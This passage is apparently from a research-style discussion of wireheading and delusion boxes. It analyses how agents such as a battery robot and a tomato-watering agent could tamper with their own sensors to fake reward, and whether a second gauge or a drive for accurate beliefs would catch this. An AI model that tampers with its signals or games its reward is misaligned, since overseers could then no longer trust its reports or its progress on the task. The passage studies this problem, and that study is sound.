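Except for keeping the meter out of reach, these designs rely on the agent's predictions or beliefs about the world, which it learned from its signals. A robot whose model can't represent the tape may still conclude that taping fills the battery. Scoring that prediction by the robot's current values doesn't help, because the prediction is wrong.

Opryshko and colleagues encountered this problem in a task where an agent waters tomatoes. If the agent steps into a bucket, every cell looks to it like a watered tomato. MCVL prevented the agent from exploiting this only when the researchers supplied a model that tracked the real tomatoes. They compare this to a person in virtual reality who still knows where they physically are, but the agent had to be given that knowledge. The researchers tested a learned model of the environment in only one of the seven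 tasks, the one with the box. It worked there, but that task only offers a false bonus and doesn't give the agent a false picture of the world.

An agent can sometimes learn to distinguish the signal from the world by temporarily tampering with the signal. In Hibbard's other example, the agent sees two bits that run through a cycle of seven steps. Two bits have only four combinations, so the world must also have some state the agent can't see. When the agent switches its delusion box on and later off, the cycle has usually advanced by the number of steps that passed in between. The shortest model that explains this has a hidden third bit and a world that keeps changing while the box is on.

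The grid world with fake diamonds allows similar learning. The agent starts with a clear view, and trying to add a fifth fake removes all the fakes. Tracking the real diamonds therefore helps a model predict future observations. If tape on a gauge could never come off, a model that predicted only the gauge could leave out the battery and still be right every time.

A second sensor could give the robot a reason to remember the battery. Suppose the battery is uncharged, but the robot believes that taping its gauge fills the battery and gives a 1% chance that taping jams the gauge on "full". With one gauge, the robot needs about 90 "full" readings before it considers the two explanations equally likely.

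The robot could also have a second, untaped gauge that is also right 95% of the time. The second gauge will usually read "not full" while the taped one reads "full". If taping fills the battery, the probability of this disagreement is 0.95 × 0.05, or 0.0475. If taping jams the first gauge, the probability is 0.86, 18 times as high. After two disagreements, the robot assigns a 77% probability to the correct explanation, that taping jams the gauge.

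The second gauge helps only if the robot's model allows for a jammed gauge and the two gauges don't fail together. Even then, a robot that wants "full" readings for their own sake would tape both gauges.

An agent that wants accurate beliefs would have a reason to install the second gauge and maintain it. But it judges their accuracy with the model it already has. If the robot were completely certain that tape fills batteries, it would expect to learn nothing about the tape from another gauge. Wanting accurate beliefs therefore mainly protects an agent that still has some doubt about its sensors.

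No one has proved that an agent can learn its model from signals it can corrupt, attach its goal to the right part of that model, and keep it there as the model changes. Hibbard shows that two particular agents avoid delusion, but doesn't claim a general theorem. Everitt and colleagues' result for belief-based rewards assumes that the agent's beliefs represent progress on the task and that the reward function can read them.
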